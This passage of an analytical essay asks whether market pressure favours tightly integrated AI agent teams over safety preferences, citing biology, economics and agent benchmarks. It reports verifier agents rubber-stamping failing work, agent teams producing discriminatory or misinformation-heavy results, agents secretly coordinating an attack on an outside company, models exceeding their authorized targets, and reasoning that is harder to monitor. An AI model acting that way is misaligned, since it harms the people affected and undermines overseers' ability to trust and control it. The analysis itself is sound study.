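3. Customers buy, and developers copy, the designs that perform well.
4. Companies that stay with looser designs lose market share.
5. Integration therefore spreads, whatever individual developers and customers prefer.

The first four steps are empirical claims, and the fifth is a conclusion from them. Existing products support the first. The second is doubtful as a general claim, since results in the controlled tests varied by task and by dimension of integration. The third is plausible, though habit and trust also influence customers. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because it requires the gap in performance to outweigh everything else customers care about.

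A market favours tightly integrated designs regardless of preferences only when those preferences are too weak to change what people buy. Suppose the ratio of tight designs' sales to loose designs' sales is multiplied by 1 + s each year. If s is 20%, tight designs that start with 10% of the market would have about half of it after 12 years and about 90% after 24. But s depends on everything that affects purchases, including concern for safety. Customers who pay extra for separate agents lower s, and if there are enough of them, s becomes negative and loose designs spread instead.

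### Selection between groups of cells

Biologists have studied how outside conditions can unify a group whose members have no tendency to unite. Every animal descends from cells that once lived and reproduced separately. Natural selection between groups could explain how cells came to work together, but it requires groups that reproduce, and the earliest clumps of cells couldn't reproduce as groups.

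Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, suggest that the environment enabled groups of cells to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits before the cells had evolved a way of reproducing as a group. For example, bacteria in a pond might get more oxygen by growing in a mat around a reed. The reeds keep the mats apart, so one mat can differ from another. When a mat collapses, cells from a surviving mat can settle on the empty reed, and the new mat resembles the one they came from. Black and colleagues call this support from the environment ecological scaffolding.

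Their mathematical model replaces the reeds with patches of food. One cell founds each patch and multiplies until the food runs out, then the population shrinks. At a fixed time T, the model pools the living cells from all patches and picks some at random to found new patches. A patch with more living cells at time T therefore leaves more descendants. Mutations change how fast the cells grow, and within a patch, fast growers always outcompete slow ones.

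At the starting growth rate of 1.8, a patch's population peaks at time 16.5. Black and colleagues ran the model 50 times with early dispersal (T = 10) and 50 times with late dispersal (T = 30), for 200 rounds each. With early dispersal, the patches were still filling up, and the cells evolved to grow as fast as the model allowed. With late dispersal, patches full of fast growers had run out of food and mostly died off, so selection between patches outweighed the advantage of fast growth within them, and the cells evolved to grow more slowly.

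The researchers then added a second type of cell that eats but can't reproduce or found a new patch. These cells disappeared when they did nothing useful. But when they helped the others disperse, and dispersal came late, the chance that a cell division produced one settled at about 8%. This is a simple version of the division between body cells and reproductive cells. But Black and colleagues stress that the patches aren't organisms, because their group-level properties would vanish at once without the patchy food and regular dispersal.

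*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment that is closer to a customer choosing between products. Each of 60 wells held a mixture of red and green bacteria, which differed only in a fluorescent marker, and the green ones grew faster. Every 48 hours, the experimenters chose 30 of the mixtures and used two samples from each to start the next 60. When they chose at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they chose the mixtures closest to half red and half green, the mixtures survived. The bacteria had no way of keeping the balance themselves, so the experimenters' choices alone maintained it.

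### Groups that their members build

Scaffolding depends on suitable conditions happening to exist. Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022), in *Design for an Individual*, object that members can also change those conditions. Cells that can affect how they are grouped might evolve to hold the group together or to scatter and break it up.

Members could also build the group structure from the start. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Ryan, Powers and Watson, 2015) describes how a mutation that makes cells stay near their relatives could lead to this. Cooperation is more beneficial among relatives, so cells with the mutation evolve to cooperate more. They then do better than other cells, which spreads the mutation further. Traits that punish cheating could spread in the same way.

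*Emergent Collective Reproduction via Evolving Neuronal Flocks* (Le, Watson and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of a related process. Only individual agents reproduced, but as they evolved to avoid predators, they formed ring-shaped flocks that grew and split in two. The evidence is mostly a few recorded splits, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

The two explanations are compatible. *Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) accepts that both matter and considers cells that build the environment that later scaffolds them.

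Watson and colleagues think division of labour helps explain why members would help build a group that overrides their own interests. When work is divided, the best choice for one member depends on what the others do. If one worker on the bicycle maker's market report has taken Asia, the other should take Europe, and vice versa. Neither choice is better in itself, so success depends on the combination.

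### How far the biology applies to agents

Customers often choose between whole systems, much as the experimenters chose between whole mixtures. When the bicycle maker buys a market report, it sees the price, the delivery date and the quality of the work, but it may know nothing about how the agents shared the job. The developer whose system did best gets paid, and other developers copy that system, so a team's internal design can spread even if no customer asked for it.

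However, scaffolding gives no reason to expect winning teams to be tightly integrated. In the basic model, cells affect each other only by eating the same food, and they evolve a different growth rate but no closer connections. Selection between groups favours whatever raises a group's score when groups are compared, so if loose teams score higher, they will spread. The second step of the argument therefore has to rest on tests of agents rather than on biology.

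The model's result about timing is more useful. A customer who judges programming agents by a one-hour demonstration will probably reward different designs from one who judges them by how easily people can change the code a year later.

Agent teams also have little of the internal conflict that scaffolding overcomes. An agent that does more of the job doesn't leave more copies of itself, so it lacks the fast-growing cell's advantage. The closest parallel is a team with agents from several suppliers, where each supplier earns more when its agent does more of the work, so a supplier might design its agent to take on tasks that another agent could do better.

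Another difference is that developers redesign their systems deliberately. Cursor saw where its agents were colliding and changed the system within months. A developer can also copy one feature of a competitor's system and leave the rest, or build a safer design before customers reward it.

Developers can reverse a design too, unless the system has come to depend on it. Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) studied the biological version of this in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*. They let a trait evolve in a model, then restored the original conditions. If each cell had a fixed tendency to stay or leave, that tendency evolved back. If cells could sense others in their patch and respond, the new behaviour could persist, because both the old and new behaviours were stable under the original conditions.

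By analogy, a company might struggle to separate agents that have trained together. If each agent had come to rely on the others' habits, separating them would worsen results for a while, and the company could lose customers during that time.

### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) applies evolutionary reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection requires variation, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, because many developers will build different systems and copy the successful ones. A company that lets its AI act without waiting for human approval can move faster than a cautious competitor. Competitors then feel pressure to do the same, even if they would all prefer to be careful.

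This is a general version of the third and fourth steps. Hendrycks mainly worries about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and a team could come under the same pressure if customers choose teams as units. But the argument is more about independence from people than integration among agents. A company could save time by removing human approval from a single agent or from a hundred agents that never communicate with each other.

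Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe an extreme case from a model by the economists Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines have a mutation that makes them multiply too fast, and the market can't reliably distinguish them from ordinary ones. The mutated machines take over until all economic activity consists of AI producing more AI and people consume nothing. The model shows that a market can select for an outcome that is terrible for everyone in it. However, it assumes that the machines' own tendencies determine how fast they multiply, whereas companies currently decide how many copies of an agent to run.

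### When a firm replaces a market

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why companies exist if prices can coordinate production. Within a company, a worker changes departments because a manager says so, not because a price has changed. Coase's answer was that using a market is costly, since buyers have to find out prices, negotiate and make a contract for each exchange. A company replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

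One giant company doesn't produce everything because, as Coase pointed out, management has costs too. As a company grows, organizing each additional task tends to cost more, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. A company therefore grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another company. Coase expected internal costs to rise faster when the transactions were more varied or more spread out.

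Buyers of AI face a similar choice. The bicycle maker could buy a search agent from one company and a writing agent from another, or buy a complete team. A team uses tokens to repeat context and keep its members consistent, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats these tokens as a firm's internal transaction costs. But agents can also lower the transaction costs of using a market, by finding suppliers and connecting their products. Coase's theory doesn't predict whether agents will become more unified, since that depends on whether internal costs or market costs fall faster.

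Later economists identified conditions that favour integration. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) summarizes the work of Oliver Williamson and others on investments that are worth much less with a different partner. Once a company has made such an investment, its partner can demand better terms. Joint training could create this problem. If the bicycle maker's research agent worked well only with one supplier's orchestrator, that supplier could raise its price, so the bicycle maker would be safer owning both or signing one long contract for both. *Redrawing the AI Map* also points out that when several suppliers contribute to a result, it can be unclear who is accountable for it. Buying from a single supplier makes that clearer.

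These theories are about ownership and control, which are only part of integration. One company can own a thousand agents that share no context, while agents from rival companies can write to the same database. So larger AI companies would not be good evidence of more unified collectives.

### Why loosely joined parts might win

Herbert Simon made the classic argument for loose connections in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and then joins ten larger groups into a watch. An interruption ruins only the group he is working on.

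If the chance of an interruption is p at each step, the average number of steps needed to complete n in a row is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

When p is 1%, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 1,170 steps to complete 111 groups of ten steps each, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long.

Simon concluded that complex systems are often nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts of each subsystem affect one another strongly but affect other subsystems only weakly. Each subsystem works almost independently in the short run and affects the others in the long run mainly through its overall results. A team of agents that research different regions and exchange only their conclusions fits this description well.

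Simon's parable of the watchmakers makes tight integration look worse than it needs to be for agents. A tightly integrated team that tests and saves its code every few minutes wouldn't lose everything after a mistake. But Simon's argument still applies to work that agents can't check until the end.

Baldwin and Clark, in *Design Rules* (2000), add that modular products are easier to improve. A module is a part that designers can change without changing the rest. Suppose a company redesigns a whole product, and the change in its value is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the company keeps the new version only when it is better, it gains about 0.4σ on average. Now suppose the product consists of j independent modules, and redesigning each one changes its value with a standard deviation of σ/√j. The company can keep the good redesigns and reject the bad ones,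 so its average gain is

j × 0.4σ/√j = 0.4σ√j

With 25 modules, the gain is five times as large. For the same reason, a company with a loose agent team can try a new model as its writer and keep the old one as its researcher. A jointly trained team might lose this option, because the new writer would not have been trained with the old researcher.

To get this advantage, designers have to decide in advance how the modules will connect and test that the modules work together. Otherwise, gaps can appear between the modules, as in the Lua rebuild. The formula also assumes that the modules are independent, but parts of one program often aren't.

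Drexler (2019) makes a similar case for AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that a collection of AI services, each with a limited task, could eventually do almost anything without any single agent having broad goals of its own. One service might design a chip and another test it, while others develop new services as customers need them. If Drexler is right, customers can get the full benefits of advanced AI without unified agents, and the second step of the selection argument fails.

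Developers have since put most of their effort into general models instead of specialized ones. This does not necessarily count against Drexler, because a general model can still do limited jobs in separate contexts, as subagents do. A more serious difficulty is that a set of limited services could act as a collective if an orchestrator directed them toward one goal. The set could then pass the behavioural test of Jørgensen and colleagues, however narrow each service was.

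### When loose connections stop paying

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, set out conditions under which markets of specialized agents would replace integrated products. Both founded a company that builds infrastructure for such markets, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. With a common format such as MCP, each new agent needs only one connection, however many other agents there are.

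Someone also has to check the results. For a task that involves k suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking as

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

The first term covers checks on each supplier's own work, which grow slowly if the company can reuse its tests (γ below 1). The second covers checks for consistency between suppliers, where q is the fraction of suppliers whose work has to agree. The constants b and d set the size of each cost.

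Suppose b and d are 1 and γ is 0.5. If none of the suppliers' work has to agree, so that q is 0, going from four suppliers to 16 doubles the cost of checking, from 2 to 4. If q is 0.1, the cost rises from 3.6 to 29.6. A little dependence between the parts can therefore make a large market of separate agents impractical. Klein and Wieczorek expect loose designs to do well in research and content work, and badly in financial ledgers and safety-critical control systems. They offer only anecdotal evidence and leave proper tests to later work.

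### What each theory predicts

Both sides can accept that closely dependent work belongs together, since Simon's subsystems are tightly integrated internally. They disagree about how large the unified groups will become and whether customers will be able to refuse them.

Prices offer one test. Suppose a customer can buy an integrated team or buy separate agents and connect them. Let a be the cost of connecting and checking the separate agents, g the value of any extra performance from integration, and w the amount the customer would pay to keep the agents separate for safety. The customer should buy the integrated team if

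price of the team − price of the separate agents < a + g − w

If a is $100 a month, g is $50 and w is $30, the customer will accept a price difference of up to $120. If better tools reduce a to $20, the limit falls to $40. *Going Headless?* (2026) predicts this kind of change, with customers paying less for the parts of a bundle that agents can easily assemble and still paying for the rest. If the price difference stays high after connecting agents becomes cheap, that would suggest that integration itself improves performance.

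In the formula, a safety preference is overridden when w is above zero but a + g is large enough for the customer to buy the integrated team anyway.

| | If selection favours unified collectives | If loosely joined parts win |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Integrated teams keep a higher price even when separate agents are easy to connect | The difference shrinks as connecting agents gets cheaper |
| Product design | Developers drop options for separating agents, and replacing one agent means retraining others | Developers keep standard connections, and adding a supplier costs about the same however many there are |
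| Market share | Tight designs gain even among customers who wanted separation | Specialized suppliers gain, except where the parts of a job depend heavily on each other |

Market share is the easiest of these to misread, because a company may gain customers by having the best model, regardless of how it connects its agents. Klein and Wieczorek expect that a few model developers could dominate even if the companies that build on their models split into smaller ones. The fairest comparison would be between products that run the same model at similar prices but integrate their agents to different degrees. Researchers would also need to ask customers, before they buy, what they would pay for separation, because a customer who has already chosen an integrated team may play down earlier doubts.

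## Do commercial incentives in fact override safety preferences?

Competition can override a company's preference for separate agents only if separating them makes their work worse or more expensive. One careful test found that strict separation of duties only slightly reduced a team's results. Another found a conflict between business results and good conduct, but in that test the more integrated design was the safer one.

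### The price of separate roles

Some of the best evidence comes from *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the Google and MIT comparison of layouts. Its 851 task templates expand to 931 tasks. Most are real bug reports from open-source software, and the rest include security repairs, data analysis and responses to system failures.

Each team has three agents. The planner reads the full requirements but can't edit files or run commands. The executor edits and tests the code but sees only a short brief and whatever the planner sends. The verifier reads the requirements, the code and the executor's test logs, and passes or fails the work. This separation of duties means no single agent can read the requirements, do the work and certify it.

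Developers usually create such roles by describing them in a prompt. The researchers compared these prompted roles with roles that the operating system enforces, where each agent has its own sandbox and message history. They used 25 tasks and models from three companies.

| | Roles requested in the prompt | Roles enforced by the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 64 of 150 (42.7%) | 60 of 148 (40.5%) |
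| Attempts by verifiers to edit the executor's code | 256 | 72 |
| Times executors did their own planning | 261 | 416 |
| Average share of turns that broke a role's rules | 6.4% | 6.2% |

The two pass rates are statistically indistinguishable, but each has a margin of error of about eight points, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss.

When roles were requested rather than enforced, verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 3.6 times as often. A verifier that rewrites the code is judging its own work, which defeats the purpose of having a verifier. Customers who compared only pass rates wouldn't notice, so a developer wouldn't lose business by enforcing roles, but wouldn't gain any either unless customers asked to see the logs.

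Enforcement also shifted some of the rule-breaking from verifiers to executors, which did much more of their own planning. One reason may be that some of the planner's instructions didn't reach the executors. In a separate analysis, planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, while executors' commands and outputs contained 24%. The 24% figure understates how much reached the executors, because an executor can follow an instruction without repeating its wording.

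The tradeoff is different for a customer whose alternative is a single agent. On 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash, the separated team scored only half a point higher than one agent on average, which could easily be chance. It scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks that were hardest for the single agent, and 7 to 10 points lower on the easiest three-fifths. Separation therefore lowers performance mainly on tasks where one agent would have done well, the same pattern as in the Google and MIT experiment.

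Using models from several suppliers, which reduces the training they share, didn't necessarily cost more. A team with a Google planner and an Anthropic executor and verifier passed 26.7% of its runs for $20.52, while an all-Anthropic team passed 22.7% for $39.58. The evidence for the lower cost is stronger than the evidence for the higher pass rate, because the gain was only three runs out of 75 and the rankings changed a lot when the researchers repeated the tests.

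### The price of checking

When verifiers gave a verdict on failing work, they approved it 49.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. Some verifiers never looked at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. In 942 of 2,025 runs, the verifier gave no valid verdict. Counting these runs as failing work that the verifier didn't approve lowers the approval rate to 22.3%.

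Verifiers rejected good work only 6.6% of the time. If a team produced 100 pieces of work and 40 were good, a verifier with these error rates would approve about 37 of the good pieces and 30 of the bad ones. A little under half of the approved work would still be faulty, compared with 60% without a check, so a customer who treated approval as a guarantee would be badly misled.

In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, removing the verifier raised the average score (the share of a task's checks that the work passes) by 5.5 points. They suggest that verifiers sometimes redirected or overwrote work that would otherwise have passed. However, every agent in that experiment ran on Gemini-3 Flash, the most lenient verifier of the three models they compared. In a wider test of 13 models on 90 tasks, seven models passed more tasks with a verifier, five passed fewer and one passed the same number. The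 strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 37.8% of tasks with a verifier and 33.3% without one.

The experiment also made checking harder than necessary, because verifiers couldn't run commands and had to rely on the executor's own test logs. A company could give its verifier a private copy of the code to test, which would keep the roles separate and make the check much more useful. This would require more computing, and TeamBench doesn't measure how much it would help.

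Putting a person in charge of approval isn't an easy fix. In a small pilot study, ten people completed 17 sessions, each with one person and two agents. The sessions typically lasted three minutes. The person certified the work as complete in 16 of them, although it met 79% of the checks on average. In another 11 sessions, all-human teams certified their work every time, and it met 60% of the checks on average.

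Separate roles therefore look affordable, but they may provide only the appearance of oversight. A company under pressure would also cut expensive safeguards that work poorly before it cut others.

### When the safer design is the integrated one

Shen and colleagues found that teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethical ones. They took their ten consulting tasks from US enforcement cases. In one task, a bank wants to make more money from lending, and in its data, poorer customers and some minority communities are the most profitable because they pay more fees and refinance more often. The real case behind this task ended in a $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending.

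In the example the researchers give, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer products. Its proposal scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team of agents proposed targeting postcodes with low household incomes and keeping paperwork to defend the practice. That proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also rated the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

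In one software task, agents had to choose news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation. In one team, an agent wrote documentation promising to minimize misinformation, but another agent wrote code that ranked misleading articles higher. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent in the matching run. The team's articles also drew more views (4.1 million, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent), so a company that looked only at traffic would have preferred the team.

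The conflict was much weaker with a newer model. The table shows the average team score minus the average single-agent score, with both scored from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Treatment of sepsis | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

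On two of the three kinds of task, the ethical gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared, and so did nearly all of the teams' business advantage. Much of that advantage seems to have come from actions that single agents wouldn't take. The researchers designed the tasks to reward misconduct. The OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap, and GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team.

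In these tests, the more profitable design split the problem among agents that each saw part of it, while the safer design kept everything in one context. Connecting the agents differently didn't help much, as the gap varied little across 90 teams with different layouts, sizes and links. A customer who worries that an agent will overlook an ethical problem may therefore want more shared context, while one who worries that an agent will certify its own work wants more separate control. Looser teams aren't consistently safer, so commercial pressure towards integration wouldn't always work against safety.

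### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation worked together to attack an outside company. This incident seemed more likely than most to make a developer give up closely connected agents.

OpenAI still uses some systems in which agents communicate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company keeps agents apart in most of its training and evaluation, but in a fraction of cases it lets a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate with one another. It also deploys systems whose agents discuss a common task through a collaboration tool. It objects to agents communicating only when they do so without permission.

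OpenAI mostly changed its security, monitoring and pace of training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI introduced stronger isolation for software that models write, and it now monitors all training and evaluation in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should stop the activity. OpenAI is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

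These measures are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it covers, and it reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". But monitoring a team of agents adds less to the bill than using the team in the first place. If a job costs $100 with one agent and $300 with several, the extra agents add $200, and monitoring them all at OpenAI's rate would add another $60. A customer willing to pay three times as much for speed could probably afford the monitoring too, though OpenAI's estimate is for its own research and may not apply to customers' work.

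OpenAI had another reason to pause besides the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had judged its unreleased Astra model a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that its own policy required a pause at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack. A rule the company had set for itself in advance therefore seems to have influenced its decision somewhat.

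On September 1, two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI launched the mathematics project that grew to about 10,000 agents. OpenAI says it kept its monitoring and isolation in place throughout. It gave the agents a stored copy of the internet for web research.

OpenAI clearly still wanted large teams, and wanted them quickly, since it started the project after hearing rumours of a competing result. But this doesn't prove that speed overrode safety. That would require OpenAI to have preferred a smaller or more divided team for safety reasons and chosen the larger one anyway, and it has described no such choice. It may have believed that a monitored team was safe enough. No customer bought the result either, so the project is evidence of competition between laboratories rather than of what the market for agents rewards.

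OpenAI's products are better evidence of customer demand. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a service in which developers can switch on a multi-agent feature. The example code uses GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the incident, and allows up to three subagents at a time. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the main agent can create, message and interrupt subagents, but developers should keep short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent. OpenAI charges nothing for the service beyond tokens and tools. Customers who prefer one agent can leave the feature off, so its availability does not show that their preference was overridden.

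### Liability, security and audits

Companies might keep agents separate to avoid having to pay for damage if something went wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) suggests that liability for rogue agents would probably fall on the company that created them. So far, the public demands have been informal. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources and the details of the attack, but his request is little evidence of what the law would make a developer pay.

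Liability could also encourage integration, since a company that buys its whole team of agents from one supplier knows whom to hold responsible. Insurers could add to this pressure by charging more for teams that nobody fully controls, or reverse it by charging more for teams that share access.

Security advice favours separation more clearly. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* recommends giving every agent its own identity, narrow permissions and explicit limits, with approval steps where an agent needs more power. It also recommends isolating login credentials, whereas Anthropic's Managed Agents apply them to a whole session by default. A company following this advice would have to restrict each agent more tightly than that default does.

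Customers may also want to know which agent did what. Arcade, which sells authorization software for agents, advises companies to ask whose permissions each action uses and whether they can prove it afterwards. Both firms profit from these concerns, so their advice shows that companies are selling separation but doesn't show how many customers will pay for it.

Agents with separate identities can still share information. The bicycle maker could give its Asia worker and Europe worker different logins, record everything they do, and still let both read the same folder. Audits and security rules are therefore likely to make agents less integrated in control and access, while leaving shared memory and joint training mostly untouched.

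The same distinction matters for regulation. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* describes a bill in the US Congress that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Such a law could allow thousands of agents to share files and messages as long as the developer could stop them all. It would restrict coupling only if the connections made a shutdown harder. A law that required a company to show who approved each action would discourage agent teams with unclear responsibilities, but it wouldn't regulate the size of those teams.

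### Do safety preferences yield or become requirements?

One reading of these events is that safety preferences last only until a competitor moves. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) predicts that market pressure will help determine how long the newer efforts last and how robust they are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to recognize the problem. In a post quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

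Anthropic also predicts that some institutions will consist only of agents where agents outcompete people on speed or cost. It warns that the benefits of autonomy come "at the expense of corrigibility [willingness to accept correction] and oversight". Like Hendrycks's argument, though, this prediction is more about removing people than about connecting agents.

Alternatively, a frightening incident may turn safety into something customers expect. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the company's pause a positive sign, and Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic also temporarily paused some of its training. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertises Astra as its most aligned model. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never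 did. Business customers have to turn on access to Astra, and its monitoring can stop suspicious work. OpenAI admits that this sometimes interrupts legitimate tasks, so it has accepted a somewhat less convenient product, at least for now.

However, OpenAI released Astra, with extra safeguards, even though it had found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. If customers had insisted on reasoning that people can follow, OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to wait. The release shows that a product can become safer in ways that buyers notice while also becoming harder to oversee, which they may not notice. This example doesn't involve tighter coupling, though.

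That difference probably matters more than how much customers care about safety in general. A company will pay to stop an agent from deleting its files or leaking its salaries, because it bears the loss. It has less reason to pay to protect strangers, or for a team that outsiders could inspect and shut down. The July incident fits this pattern. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the safeguards on the company's products at the time would have prevented the attack. The attack happened in internal tests, which had weaker protection and no customers to demand more.

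Preferences for separate permissions and clear records therefore have a good chance of becoming ordinary product requirements, especially if enforcing roles adds as little overhead as it did in TeamBench. There is no obvious customer demand for limits on how many agents work together or on training them to cooperate. Those limits are more likely to be dropped if they slow a company down, unless liability or regulation makes that company pay for harm to others. There is still no clear public case of a customer or developer giving up a looser team of agents that it preferred for safety reasons.
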